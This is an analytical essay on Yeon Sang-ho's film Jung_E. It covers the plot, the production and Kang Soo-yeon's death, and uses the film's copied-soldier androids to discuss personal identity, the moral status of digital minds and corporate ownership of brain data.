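# Jung_E (2023): a soldier's copied mind, combat robots and digital personhood

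## The film's story, setting and making

*Jung_E* (정이) is a South Korean science-fiction film. Yeon Sang-ho, best known abroad for the zombie film *Train to Busan* (2016) and the series *Hellbound* (2021), wrote and directed it, and Netflix released it on 20 January 2023. In the story, the company Kronoid copies the brain of a comatose soldier and runs the copies in android bodies, hoping to build the perfect combat machine. The soldier's daughter leads the work, and the androids remember having a daughter. The film is of interest to people who care about digital minds because it treats copying as a business. Kronoid makes one android after another from a single recording, hurts them, scraps them when they fail and, once the war is nearly over, looks for another market for them.

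Kronoid attempts mind uploading, which means recording a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a machine. Whether the android that wakes up is still the soldier is a question of personal identity, meaning what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Shooting the androids wrongs them, rather than just damaging equipment, only if they have moral status. Legal personhood means being recognized by law as a holder of rights. Something can have legal personhood without moral status. A company, for example, is a legal person, but few people think anyone can be cruel to it.

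### The war and the copying

Most of the action takes place in 2194. Climate change has raised the seas and left Earth barely habitable, and much of humanity has moved to about eighty shelters in space, between Earth and the Moon's orbit. Shelters 8, 12 and 13 broke away as the Adrian Republic and attacked the others, which fight back as the Allied Forces. The war has lasted forty years. People who stayed on Earth mostly make munitions. *JUNG_E* (Ostby, 2023), Netflix's guide to the film, places the story among the shelters, but this appears to be a mistake, because Daum's *Yeon Sang-ho tells another dystopian story through sci-fi film 'Jung_E'* (2023) sets it on Earth. According to TenAsia's *How was K-SF's 'Jeongi' created through Engine Visual Wave?*, the effects company Engine Visual Wave designed Kronoid's headquarters as part of a flooded city, with plastic robots because plastic does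 not rust.

Captain Yun Jung-yi (Kim Hyun-joo) is an Allied mercenary with a long run of victories, and Looper's *The Ending Of Netflix's Jung_E Explained* notes that she is famous enough to have her own action figure. She fights to pay for the treatment of her young daughter, Yun Seo-hyun, who has a lung tumour. On the day of Seo-hyun's operation, Jung-yi leaves for a mission that could end the war, and the girl gives her a small doll for luck. Jung-yi loses the doll during the battle, and when she catches sight of it and thinks of her daughter, an enemy robot shoots her. She falls into a coma. The war continues, and part of the public comes to blame her for that.

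Kronoid then offers a bargain. The company takes Jung-yi's brain data, which is the film's term for the stored record from which it makes copies, and in return it pays for her care and for Seo-hyun's schooling and living costs. (The contract is the cheapest of three kinds, and the copies get no rights under it.)

Summaries of the film disagree about when the battle took place. This Is Barry, a film-explanation site, dates the battle and the daughter's operation to 2163, thirty-one years before the main story. Netflix's official synopsis, *JUNG_E*, and Dexter Studios (2023), a company that worked on the effects, both give a gap of thirty-five years, which puts the battle in about 2159. Netflix's figure seems the better one to follow.

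The synopsis does not state who agreed to the copying, and other sources disagree. *The Brain as Myth* (Lee and Yoon, 2025), in its sequence-by-sequence breakdown of the film, lists the consent as Jung-yi's own, given after her injuries. This Is Barry describes a family with no real choice but to accept. The Cinemaholic's *Netflix's JUNG_E Ending, Explained* attributes the permission to Seo-hyun. But Jung-yi was in a vegetative state and could not consent, and Seo-hyun was a small child when her mother was injured, so an adult relative most likely decided for both of them.

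It is also unclear whether Jung-yi is still alive in 2194. Looper treats her as dead by then, as do Lee and Yoon, and the Daum article calls her Seo-hyun's "late mother". Netflix's synopsis mentions the vegetative state but no death. A cast list on the film database akay-tmdb includes an actress as "Old Jung-yi", and a MyDramaList user took her to be in a coma throughout. These last two sources are weak, but if the film does show her in old age, she outlived the battle by decades, even if she died before 2194.

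### The project in 2194

The film opens with the lost battle and introduces the laboratory about six and a half minutes later. Seo-hyun, now grown up (Kang Soo-yeon), leads the research team. She works under the laboratory's director, Kim Sang-hoon (Ryu Kyung-soo), a loud man who tells bad jokes and has a low opinion of androids. Jung_E is the name of both the project and each android that runs a copy of Jung-yi's brain. Every Jung_E has Jung-yi's face and fights a simulation of her last mission. The aim is to get past the moment when she fell, but none of them succeeds. After each failure, the laboratory destroys the artificial brain and starts again.

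Yeon said in Asia Economy's *The Power of Melodrama That Smashes Robots and Aliens* that the army wants a human mind because the war has turned to guerrilla fighting and advances in hacking have made ordinary machines unsuitable for it. Kronoid wants Jung-yi's loyalty and willpower as well as her tactics and skill. Seo-hyun wants Jung_E to succeed because that would restore her mother's name.

Then Seo-hyun learns that her childhood cancer has come back and that she has about three months to live. She could have her brain data moved into an artificial body, but she does not accept the offer. At the laboratory, Sang-hoon shoots a Jung_E in the leg during a test. A region of the brain map that nobody can identify lights up in yellow, and the android briefly fights better but still fails like the rest.

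Before the team can make use of this, the chairman of Kronoid tells Seo-hyun to end the project. He says the two sides are about to sign a peace treaty, so no one will need combat AI, and the company will turn to household robots. When Sang-hoon freezes in mid-conversation, the chairman explains to Seo-hyun that the director is an android running a copy of the chairman's own younger mind. Sang-hoon believes he is human. Upset by the cancellation, he tortures a Jung_E to try to activate the yellow region again, but fails.

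Seo-hyun then visits a member of her team at home and finds a scantily dressed Jung_E there. He tells her that Kronoid has asked him to look into using the model as a sex robot. The company may now use her mother's face and mind for a purpose that has nothing to do with the heroism Seo-hyun hoped to commemorate.

What Seo-hyun wants changes after she asks a Jung_E what went through her mind at the moment of failure, and Jung_E answers that she was thinking of her daughter. The Cinemaholic notes that Seo-hyun had long wondered whether her mother resented her, since Jung-yi went to war to pay for her treatment. The copy's reply gives her an answer and also explains the yellow region, which has to do with Jung-yi's memories of her child.

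### The escape

Before the final simulation, Seo-hyun sends her colleagues away and prepares the android alone. According to Netflix Life's *Jung_E ending explained* (2023), she switches off the administrator control so that Jung_E can act for herself, and deletes most of the yellow region so that Jung_E will not remember having a daughter. She also tells Jung_E that there will be a shot when she wakes, and that she must dodge it and pretend to be hit. In Ready Steady Cut's *Jung_E Ending Explained (In Detail)* (2023), Seo-hyun tells the android who she is and that her daughter is safe.

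Seo-hyun also wipes the project's data from Kronoid's systems. Ready Steady Cut and The Envoy Web both report this but differ on exactly when she does it. The deletion is easy to miss among the fighting, but the escape would achieve much less without it, because the company could make another Jung_E from the data.

The trick works at first. Jung_E drops as if dead, the staff take her away for disposal, and she breaks free. Sang-hoon doubts what he saw, reviews the footage, and raises the alarm. He sends the newer combat androids after her. One tears off her arm and another has her by the throat when Seo-hyun arrives and shuts it down.

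Jung_E is now badly damaged, and her face would give them both away. Seo-hyun moves the artificial brain from the old body into a plain combat robot with no human face, which remains Jung_E's body for the rest of the film. The police robots burst in, shoot the body with Jung-yi's face, and only afterwards discover that the brain is gone. By then Seo-hyun, looking wounded, and Jung_E, looking like an ordinary robot, have walked out of the room together.

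Seo-hyun and Jung_E get as far as an elevated train, where Sang-hoon is waiting. He shoots Seo-hyun after she tells him that she erased herself from Jung_E's memory to set Jung_E free. Jung_E fights him, and he sees from the damage to his body that he is a machine, which only makes him angrier. More police robots join the fight, the train hits another train, and its rear end begins to break away with Jung_E and Sang-hoon on it. Seo-hyun, bleeding, shoots a cable loose for Jung_E to grab, and Sang-hoon falls with the wreckage.

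Seo-hyun tells Jung_E to leave her, run, and live her own life. Jung_E hesitates, then hugs her and rubs her cheek against Seo-hyun's, as Jung-yi used to do when her daughter was small. Netflix Life attributes this to the incomplete deletion, which left some of the yellow region in place. Jung_E then leaves, and in the last shot she stands on a rock in the mountains, looking around.

Lee and Yoon, like The Cinemaholic, believe Seo-hyun dies on the train. Netflix Life leaves her fate open, but with her wound and only three months to live, she would die soon anyway. This Is Barry doubts that Jung_E will stay free, because Kronoid owns her new body and can probably track it.

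### How the film came about

The story is Yeon's original work. TenAsia's *Netflix movie 'Jungi' released on January 20th* reports that he ‌recalled at a press event on 12 January 2023 that he wrote it with no plan to film it. Science fiction is rare in Korean cinema and expensive to make, and he thought investors would expect broad entertainment, but this was one woman's private story. He changed his mind when he thought of casting Kang Soo-yeon as Seo-hyun.

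Kang had acted since the age of four and was the first Korean to win best actress at the Venice film festival, for *The Surrogate Womb*. She had not made a feature film for about a decade. Yeon said in an interview on 18 January, in TenAsia's *'Jung_E' Yeon Sang-ho*, that she did not reply to his first text message because she thought it was spam.

Climax Studio produced the film on a budget of about 20 billion won (roughly 16 million US dollars), and shooting ran from November 2021 to January 2022. For the robot fights, Dexter Studios put motion-capture sensors on martial artists and used the recordings to animate the robots. Kim Hyun-joo plays both Jung-yi and the androids with Jung-yi's face, so she had to stop abruptly in the middle of an action and then resume at full emotional intensity. She told reporters that the idea had frightened her.

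Kang died before the film was released. She suffered a cardiac arrest at home in Seoul on 5 May 2022 and died in hospital two days later, aged 55, without regaining consciousness. TenAsia's *The deceased Kang Soo-yeon, 2nd anniversary* (2024) also mentions a cerebral haemorrhage. She had finished her scenes and come back to re-record dialogue. The film ends with a dedication to her.

In his January interviews, Yeon described two aims. One was to combine science fiction with classic Korean melodrama, the kind meant to make an audience cry. He told TenAsia that he had wanted to do this from the start, and that he thought Kang's elegant, old-fashioned style of acting suited it. He told Asia Economy that he had in mind a daughter who has to say goodbye to her mother.

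Yeon also wanted to tell a story in which Jung-yi gets completely free of other people's ideologies. He said at the press event that these had turned her into an object, both as a hero and as a mother. After Kang's death, he came to see the story as Kang's too, because she had been a public figure from a very young age and regretted not having had an ordinary childhood. According to Daum, he also asked a more general question at the press event: "is humanity something that only belongs to humans?"

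The second aim explains why Seo-hyun, a loving daughter, deletes herself from Jung_E's memory. On Yeon's account, being a mother is one of the roles that Jung-yi has to escape. But a melodrama about a farewell needs someone who knows she is saying goodbye, so a little of the memory survives for the scene on the train. Yeon also speaks of Jung-yi as the one who goes free, but the figure on the rock is an android with a copy of her brain. The escape does nothing for the original Jung-yi, who may or may not still be in her hospital bed.

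## How the film copies a mind, and whether the copy is the same person

### From brain data to android

Kronoid's brain data records the structure of Jung-yi's cortex. According to We Got This Covered's *'Jung_E' ending, explained. Does 'Jung_E' have a post-credits scene?* (2023), Jung-yi's own mother agreed to the copying. To make a Jung_E, technicians load the data into a manufactured brain, put the brain into an android body with artificial skin, and switch it on. The Jung_E who wakes up does not know that decades have passed. When Seo-hyun talks to one, the copy thinks it is still the day of the mission and wants to know how her daughter's operation went.

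The replay of the last battle starts shortly before Jung-yi fell, and the researchers follow a three-dimensional map of Jung_E's brain on a control panel. In Lee and Yoon's description of these screens, which is the most detailed, green marks combat instinct, red marks pain and blue marks tactics. The researchers adjust all three with simple hand gestures, making Jung_E fight harder or feel more pain. When she fails, they destroy her brain, however well it performed.

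A yellow area first appears on the map with the eighteenth Jung_E, the one Sang-hoon shoots in the leg. The column in Asia Economy notes that a label on the screen reads "unidentified area increasing". Sang-hoon assumes the area is a source of combat drive.

### What the yellow region does

The same area lights up far more strongly when Seo-hyun talks with a Jung_E about her daughter. No character explains why, as Looper's *Small Details You Missed In Netflix's Jung_E* points out, so viewers have to connect the two scenes themselves.

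It is less clear whether the yellow activity helps Jung_E or gets her shot. Auralcrave's *Jung_E ending explained: what is the yellow brain area?* (2023) and Looper's list of details treat it as the source of her best fighting, because she wants to get home to her daughter. This Is Barry interprets it as worry about the operation, which distracts Jung_E from the battle, and Looper's guide to the ending also connects it with her failures. The Envoy Web says both that the yellow spike is Jung-yi's will to fight and that erasing it removes a weakness.

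Both readings are probably right. Jung_E's attachment to her daughter gives her a reason to get up again after she is shot in the leg, but it also distracts her from the robot that is about to shoot her when she notices that the doll is gone. In Asia Economy's *How Wonderful It Would Have Been If I Had Worked with Kang Soo-yeon* (2023), Kim Hyun-joo, who plays her, called the love between parents and children the greatest power humans have and also a weakness. She said it explains why Jung-yi loses her will to fight and why she regains it.

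Seo-hyun deletes yellow data before the final simulation, but she also warns Jung_E about the shot, so nobody can tell whether Jung_E would have survived without the warning. The Cinemaholic reports that this Jung_E is really shot, and infers that her memories of her daughter are inseparable from her brain. The report that she is shot looks like a mistake, because the other accounts say she pretends to be hit, and the escape depends on her pretending.

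The accounts also disagree about how much of the yellow area Seo-hyun removes before the escape. Auralcrave says she turns it down to zero and The Envoy Web says she erases all of it, while Netflix Life and This Is Barry suggest some of it remains. The cheek rub on the train suggests that something survives. Jung_E might know who Seo-hyun is because Seo-hyun told her in the laboratory, but that would not explain how she knows the gesture.

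### Lee and Yoon's objections

Lee and Yoon think that all this is bad neuroscience and gives viewers a false idea of the mind. They borrow their method from the French critic Roland Barthes, whose *Mythologies* (1957) describes how an ordinary image can take on a second meaning that people come to accept as common sense. At first, the green bundle on Kronoid's screen stands only for combat instinct. But as the researchers drag it up and down and Jung_E's behaviour changes, it comes to stand for the broader idea that a human mind is a set of quantities a technician can read and adjust. Lee and Yoon add that the map looks credible because it resembles tractography, a real technique that uses MRI scans to trace bundles of nerve fibres and shows them in colour.

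Lee and Yoon mainly criticize the film for putting each memory and ability in its own region of the brain, cut off from the rest. In their account of the plot's reasoning, one region stores Jung-yi's memories of her daughter, stimulating it produces love, love makes her want to survive, and wanting to survive makes her a better tactician. This reminds them of what Barthes wrote about Einstein's brain, which people in the 1950s imagined held a secret of the universe. They object that the film uses love to explain everything and so never has to consider how anyone would build such a machine, though they don't require science fiction to be accurate in every detail.

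They cite decades of research on how experience rewires the brain as evidence against the film's picture, along with a 2022 study by Roy, Park and colleagues. That study searched mouse brains for engram cells, neurons that change when an animal learns something and help store the memory. It found evidence that a single memory involves connected groups of these cells in many parts of the brain.

This is strong evidence against a single region holding all of Jung-yi's memories of her child. Parts of the brain still do different jobs, however, and damage to particular areas causes particular losses, such as the loss of speech. The ending may also be closer to the science than Lee and Yoon say. If Seo-hyun erased the whole yellow region, as Auralcrave and The Envoy Web say, the cheek rub must come from somewhere else in the brain, as expected if memories are spread out. If she left some of the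 region in place, the scene is consistent with memories being either spread out or stored in one region.

Lee and Yoon also object that Jung_E never learns. People who keep running into the same problem change what they do, but Jung_E falls at the same point every time. The Asia Economy column makes a similar complaint and contrasts the film with *Edge of Tomorrow* (2014), in which a soldier relives one battle and remembers each attempt.

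Part of this objection fails, because no Jung_E faces the shot twice. Each one wakes from the same record with no memory of the others, so she can't learn from what happened to them. The researchers are supposed to learn by starting from the same mind each time and changing the settings. But this is still a poor way to produce a good soldier. Kronoid could let one Jung_E keep her memories and try again, but it destroys each brain along with anything it has just learned. Seo-hyun gets a Jung_E past the shot at the first attempt by telling her that it is coming. Kronoid might answer that it needs a soldier who can cope with surprises, and that a Jung_E who knows what will happen proves nothing, but then it should test her in more than one battle.

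Nobody can yet do any of this with a real human brain. Researchers call the goal whole-brain emulation, and it would require at least a map of the connections between individual neurons. MRI works on living people, and the Human Connectome Project, which Lee and Yoon mention, collected scans and other data from more than 1,200 adults. But these scans show only bundles of fibres. To see single connections, scientists cut a dead brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of this kind for an adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Even a complete map would leave out much of what a working copy needs, such as how strongly each connection acts. Kronoid also copies Jung-yi while leaving her alive, which would be impossible if her brain had to be sliced.

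### Which of them is Jung-yi

The Asia Economy column argues that Jung_E has human rather than artificial intelligence, because she feels pain, gets discouraged and loves her child. That fairly describes what Kronoid is trying to make. But the android could have a human mind without having Jung-yi's, and philosophers disagree about what would make the mind hers.

On the bodily view, a person is a living human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. This view explains how someone can be the same person as a baby who remembered nothing. It is harder to reconcile with brain transplants, because if surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say that you had gone with it.

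On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a person lasts as long as the right chain of memories, intentions and character traits continues. You do not have to remember being five if overlapping links connect you to that child. A person could therefore survive in a machine. The difficulty is branching, where one mind continues in two or more copies. In the 1950s, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wakes up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes. The same thing could happen to the man's brother, and they could not both be Fawkes, because they would then be the same person as each other. Many defenders of the psychological view therefore add that the chain must not branch.

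Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. Suppose surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, he would have been that person. He cannot be both people, and there is no reason why he should be one rather than the other, so strictly speaking he no longer exists. But each survivor has everything that would have counted as survival if the other had died, and Parfit did not see how this could be as bad as death. He concluded that we should care instead about psychological continuity and connectedness, which can hold between one person and several later ones and can be stronger or weaker. Many people find this hard to accept, since if a machine made a replica of you and you then learned that you had three days to live, the replica might not comfort you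 much.

On the bodily view, the comatose woman is Jung-yi for as long as she lives. On the psychological view, whether she is still Jung-yi depends on what is left in her brain. Kronoid made its recording after the injury, and the androids remember the daughter and the mission, so her memories must have survived it. That makes her more like someone under deep anaesthetic than someone whose mind has gone. Parfit could agree and still think that her survival is worth very little to her if she never wakes up, and that a copy that can think and act has more of what matters.

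The many copies cannot all be Jung-yi. On the bodily view, none of them is. On the psychological view, each would have a good claim to be her if she were the only copy, but together they are a case of branching, where one mind continues in several successors. Kronoid destroys each copy before it tests the next, but this does not remove the branching, because the eighteenth Jung_E continues from the recording, not from the seventeenth.

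Parfit compared dying while one's replica lives on to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the last half hour before sleep. By that comparison, a Jung_E whom Kronoid destroys after a short battle loses only her memories since waking, as long as another Jung_E is made from the same record. This leaves open whether her pain matters. Once Seo-hyun wipes the data, no more copies can be made, so a Jung_E who dies after that loses much more.

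Seo-hyun transplants Jung_E's brain into the plain combat robot without copying it, so the chain of psychological continuity does not branch. On the psychological view Jung_E survives, and on Parfit's view she keeps everything that matters. A strict bodily view, if it applies to androids at all, would imply that the police robots destroyed Jung_E and that a stranger left with Seo-hyun. That is hard to believe, and many people who prefer a physical account of identity would say that a person goes where her brain goes. Netflix Life calls the robot on the train "the real Captain Yun". She is the same Jung_E who woke up for the last simulation, but this does not make her Jung-yi, because Jung_E was already a copy before the transplant.

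Deleting the yellow region alters Jung_E's mind, which makes no difference on the bodily view. On the psychological view, she is most likely still the same Jung_E, since she keeps her skills, her temperament and most of her past, and people survive worse amnesia. But without her memories of her daughter, she remembers a career but not why she chose it. Parfit's view can account for this loss because connectedness comes in degrees, and the altered Jung_E is less closely connected to Jung-yi than the other copies were. This complicates Yeon's aim of setting Jung-yi free, because each part of her that Seo-hyun deletes weakens the connection between Jung-yi and the Jung_E who escapes.

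### Sang-hoon and the chairman

Jung-yi never wakes up in the film, so it is easy to see Jung_E as her return. This is harder with Sang-hoon, because he runs the brain data of the chairman, who is still walking around. According to This Is Barry, the chairman wanted to live for ever and built Sang-hoon to hold his mind, but this failed. Looper notes how alike the two are. Both joke at the wrong moments, and a woman at headquarters, who seems to know that Sang-hoon is a copy, laughs at one of his outbursts and tells him that he can't hide his feelings "either".

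The chairman and his copy, Sang-hoon, are still two people. Sang-hoon is furious when the chairman cancels the project. The chairman can freeze Sang-hoon and talk about him while he stands there, and Sang-hoon's fall from the train does not kill the chairman. Sang-hoon also continues his original less fully than Jung_E continues hers. Each unaltered Jung_E wakes up believing she is Jung-yi, but Sang-hoon thinks he is Kim Sang-hoon, so he presumably does not remember being the chairman.

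The chairman and Sang-hoon are also a problem for the rule against branching. Taken strictly, the rule implies that the young chairman ceased to exist when Sang-hoon woke up, although he had only been recorded. Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as whoever later continues him most closely, which would make the old man the chairman and Sang-hoon someone else. But then Jung_E might become Jung-yi just because the patient in the hospital died, without any change in herself. Williams thought that whether two people are the same person should depend only on those two, and this seems right. The best answer is that Jung_E is not Jung-yi, even though she has most of what Jung-yi would have wanted to survive.

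### Yeon on identity in 2026

Yeon has since made another film about a mother and a copy. In *Paradise Lost*, which opened in South Korea on 21 October 2026, Kim Hyun-joo plays So-young, whose son has been missing for nine years. In *'Train to Busan' director builds low-budget paradise to test human existence*, Baek (2026) writes that So-young talks every day to a virtual version of him in augmented reality. Then the real son comes back, grown up and a stranger to her.

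Yeon discussed the two sons with the Associated Press in November 2026. Park (2026), in *South Korean director Yeon Sang-ho revisits AI themes in latest thriller*, quotes him as saying that "continuity in a relationship is key to seeing someone as the same person". The AI boy had provided that continuity for nine years, but Yeon doubted that the relationship was real, because the AI gives So-young suitable reactions and does not truly think. He suggested that an AI has started to think when it answers an instruction with "I don't want to", which he said his children do and AI does not.

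Yeon was talking about *Paradise Lost* and present-day AI, which he sees as a reflection of what its users want. He was not talking about copies of human brains, so we cannot tell from his answer what he thinks about Jung_E. He is also wrong that AI never refuses. Chatbots often turn down requests, largely because their developers trained them to, so a refusal alone does not show that a machine is thinking.

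His remark about relationships is about how we come to see someone as the same person, and we can be wrong about that. Seo-hyun accepts Jung_E as her mother after a gap of thirty-five years, and after deleting most of Jung_E's memories of her.

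## Whether the copies have moral status, and who may own them

Jung_E can matter morally even if she is not Jung-yi. If she feels pain when Sang-hoon shoots her in the leg, he has wronged her. In the film, though, what people may do to her depends on a contract that one of Jung-yi's relatives signed decades earlier.

### Three contracts and a test

When Seo-hyun learns that she is dying, she can choose between three types of contract for moving into an artificial body. Type A costs the most. According to The Envoy Web, it includes a brain backup before the transfer and one artificial body, and the customer keeps full human rights. This Is Barry adds that the copy is private and that there is only one. Type B is cheaper (slightly, according to The Envoy Web; vastly, according to Looper), but the government can access the brain data, and the customer loses the rights to marry, adopt children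 and move about freely. Type C, which Jung-yi's family signed, is free, but the customer gives ownership of the brain data to a company, which can make any number of copies and use them however it likes.

Suppose technicians made two copies of Seo-hyun from one recording, the first under a Type A contract and the second under Type C. Both would wake up with the same memories and the same fear of dying, but the first could marry or leave the building, while the second would be company property. Their minds don't explain this difference, so the contracts make legal personhood depend on payment. Real governments also sell some legal advantages, such as residence permits for investors, but people who don't buy them don't become property.

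Being copied from a rich person does not always protect a copy, either. The chairman could presumably have afforded any contract, yet he can switch off his own copy, Sang-hoon, in the middle of a conversation. Type A seems to protect a customer who moves into a machine, but not a spare copy that a rich man makes of himself.

Humans in the film also have to take a regular "ethics test" to show that they are not androids in disguise. Looper traces it to the Voight-Kampff test in *Blade Runner* (1982), which looks for involuntary bodily reactions to upsetting questions, many of them about animals. In *The Representation of the Cyborg in Contemporary East Asian Science Fiction*, Trần, Trần and colleagues (2026) list some of the questions Seo-hyun has to answer. They include whether she has ever had a pet, named an object she felt attached to, written more than three lines of poetry while watching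 a sunset, or paid far more than she intended for an original work of art.

These questions would not distinguish Jung-yi from a good copy of her. A Jung_E remembers the doll her daughter gave her, so she could talk about her attachment to it as well as Jung-yi could, and many humans have never written poetry. If the test measures bodily reactions, it may detect an artificial body, but the examiner would learn little about the mind inside. Trần and colleagues suspect that the test's real purpose is to collect data about Seo-hyun's feelings for a future copy. That is a guess, though Kronoid would certainly have a use for such data.

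### The argument for moral status

The case for Jung_E's moral status rests on three premises:

1. Jung-yi matters morally for her own sake because she can suffer and wants to live.
2. Each Jung_E can suffer and wants to live too.
3. What a mind runs on, and how it came into existence, make no moral difference by themselves.

If all three are true, each Jung_E matters for the same reasons as Jung-yi.

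The first premise is hard to reject. If Jung-yi mattered only because she is human, an intelligent alien who begged us to stop hurting it would have no claim on us. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the third premise in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They argued that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, whether they are made of silicon or carbon matters no more than the colour of their skin. They did not claim that a computer can be conscious, so most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

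The film gives plenty of evidence that the copies can suffer. The researchers have a control for Jung_E's pain. Sang-hoon shoots one Jung_E in the leg, and according to Trần and colleagues, the laboratory also has an android's arm sawn off, to see what happens on the brain map. When Seo-hyun later wakes the damaged android, it is relieved to hear that its daughter's operation went well. The Spool's *JUNG_E sends its late star off in melancholy science fiction style* describes confusion and terror in the copy's rare moments outside battle. We rely on signs like these to tell when other people are suffering.

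Jung_E's origin makes her signs of pain more convincing. She reacts as she does because Kronoid copied the brain that made Jung-yi react that way. A puppet can be made to scream without any such brain, and a chatbot can write movingly about pain because it learned from people who have felt it.

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a brain need not have a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. He held that consciousness depends on what biological brains can physically do, and that a program only imitates the pattern of that activity. If he was right, a Jung_E might cry out, limp and ask after her daughter without feeling anything.

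David Chalmers has a good reply to Searle. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that responded to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did, your brain would end up entirely artificial but your behaviour would never change. If the chips couldn't support experience, any pain you were in would have to fade or vanish at some point while you sincerely insisted that it hurt as much as ever. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that the pain would stay. Searle could accept that sincere people might be wrong about their own pain, but that is hard to accept. His objection may not apply to Jung_E anyway, because he allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Kronoid runs her on a manufactured brain, and the film does not explain how closely it works like a living one.

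For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience was 90%, and they considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of it. But the survey probably attracted people who already took digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge.

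We should also be careful about the film's evidence because the same actress plays Jung-yi and the androids, as Lee and Yoon note. Viewers see a human being in pain and naturally believe it, but Yeon could have filmed the same scenes if the androids felt nothing. In *Programmed Pain*, a dissertation on robot fiction, Sexton argues that stories use robots' bodies to make human trauma visible. The torture scenes may therefore show more about Seo-hyun's grief than about what an android would feel.

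The last part of the film helps a little in separating sympathy for Jung_E from the effect of Jung-yi's face. Viewers who still want Jung_E to escape after the brain transplant no longer see that face, though they may just be remembering it. Few viewers will worry about what it is like to be one of the police robots, which never had human faces.

I don't expect these doubts to help Kronoid much. The company wants a copy close enough to Jung-yi to share her willpower and her response to pain, and the closer the copy gets, the less reason Kronoid has to think it isn't conscious. Even a moderate chance that Jung_E can suffer is a strong reason not to saw off her arm.

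### Whether destroying a copy harms anyone

Kronoid destroys each Jung_E after she fails, but the recording survives. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. He thinks it is worse when the thing destroyed is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. On this view, deleting the last copy of a mind should count as murder, but deleting a copy that can be restored from another seems "at worst like property damage".

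By this rule Kronoid does very little wrong, because each Jung_E takes only a few memories with her. (Trần and colleagues write that the laboratory keeps the brains and destroys only the bodies, which would make the loss even smaller. Lee and Yoon report the opposite, and Trần and colleagues may be thinking of the brain data.)

Aaronson likes that his rule does not mention experience, since we may never know whether a copied mind is conscious, but this means the rule leaves out pain. If a surgeon operates without an anaesthetic and then gives the patient a drug that erases the memory, the patient has nothing to complain about the next day, but the operation hurt just as much. Starting again from Jung-yi's recording also removes the memory of the pain, but the earlier Jung_E still felt it. No Jung_E gets used to being shot, because each one wakes up expecting to win and go home to her daughter,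 as the one before her did.

Aaronson suspects that the laws of physics may prevent anyone from copying a living human brain exactly, so he expects that killing an ordinary human will always destroy something irreplaceable. But Type A customers in the film have a backup, so his rule also has the odd result that killing one of them would be property damage, while killing someone who had never been scanned would be murder. A backup may well make death less bad, as Parfit's comparison with the sleeping pill suggests, but surely not so much less bad that the killing is only property damage.

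Aaronson's rule gives a better answer about the Jung_E who escapes. She is the last copy, so destroying her would count as murder. The rule also counts against Seo-hyun, who deletes most of this Jung_E's memories of her daughter and gets rid of the recording that could have restored them. Seo-hyun means well, but Jung_E has no say in the loss of her own memories.

It is hard to decide how many victims Kronoid has, because people can clone a digital system or split it into several, a problem Shiller (2026) discusses in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. He mostly counts the roles that AI systems fill, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred. By that method, a series of Jung_Es in the same job looks like one test subject. This may be useful for forecasting, but it is the wrong way to count injuries, because if eighteen Jung_Es are shot in turn,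 each of them feels it. Caviola and Saad asked how soon digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The median answer for a billion humans was within five years of the first digital mind. Measuring total welfare capacity avoids the need to decide where one individual ends and the next begins.

### Kronoid's claim to own them

Kronoid's contract did some good. The company's money paid for the education of a sick child from a poor family, who grew up to lead a research team. The project was also meant to end the war. Many people think governments are justified in conscripting soldiers without their consent in an emergency. Some would likewise accept the brief suffering of a few dozen Jung_Es if it saved thousands of lives.

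But conscripts keep many of their rights, and their service ends. No army could defend torturing its own recruits to see which parts of their brains were active. In the film, the emergency ends through a treaty, without a successful Jung_E, and Kronoid still keeps the data.

The consent is also weak. Ready Steady Cut reports that Seo-hyun's grandmother signed over Jung-yi's image and likeness along with her brain. According to The Spool, Kronoid holds a copyright on the brain patterns and sells action figures and other merchandise. Someone deciding for an unconscious patient should normally choose what the patient would have wanted. Jung-yi risked her life to pay for her daughter's treatment, so she might well have let Kronoid copy her brain for her daughter's sake, but it seems much less likely that she would have agreed to every possible use forever. Her family also had little room to bargain.

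Even Jung-yi's own signature would not have been enough, because the copies never agreed to anything. Kronoid can't claim that they inherited her promises along with her memories, because she was unconscious when her family made the bargain and so promised nothing. The copies are also not Jung-yi. Parents can't sell their children, even though they can sign contracts for them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may not even sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. Kronoid could perhaps own the recording, as a hospital owns its files, without owning any person created from it.

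Trần and colleagues compare the film with Chi Ta-wei's novel *The Membranes*, in which a mother gives a corporation custody of her child Momo's brain. The brain repairs machines for twenty years while Momo believes that she runs a beauty salon. Trần and colleagues argue that in both stories a mind becomes an information good, which companies can store, copy and put to new uses, as Kronoid does when it switches from military uses to housework and sex.

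According to Looper, Kronoid has the model reprogrammed for sex work. This does not breach the contract, since Type C allows any use, but the grandmother could not give sexual consent on Jung-yi's behalf by signing it. Much of the moral judgment depends on what the reprogramming does. If it leaves Jung-yi's mind intact, the company is selling the chance to rape someone. If it makes the android willing, Kronoid has altered a person so that she will not object. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that it would be wrong to create human-like AI systems that are content to be servants, and changing an existing mind to make it content seems worse. If nothing of the mind remains, the android is not a victim, though Jung-yi and her daughter could still object to the use of her face.

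Housework would be forced labour if a Jung_E could not refuse or leave, even though she might prefer it to being shot.

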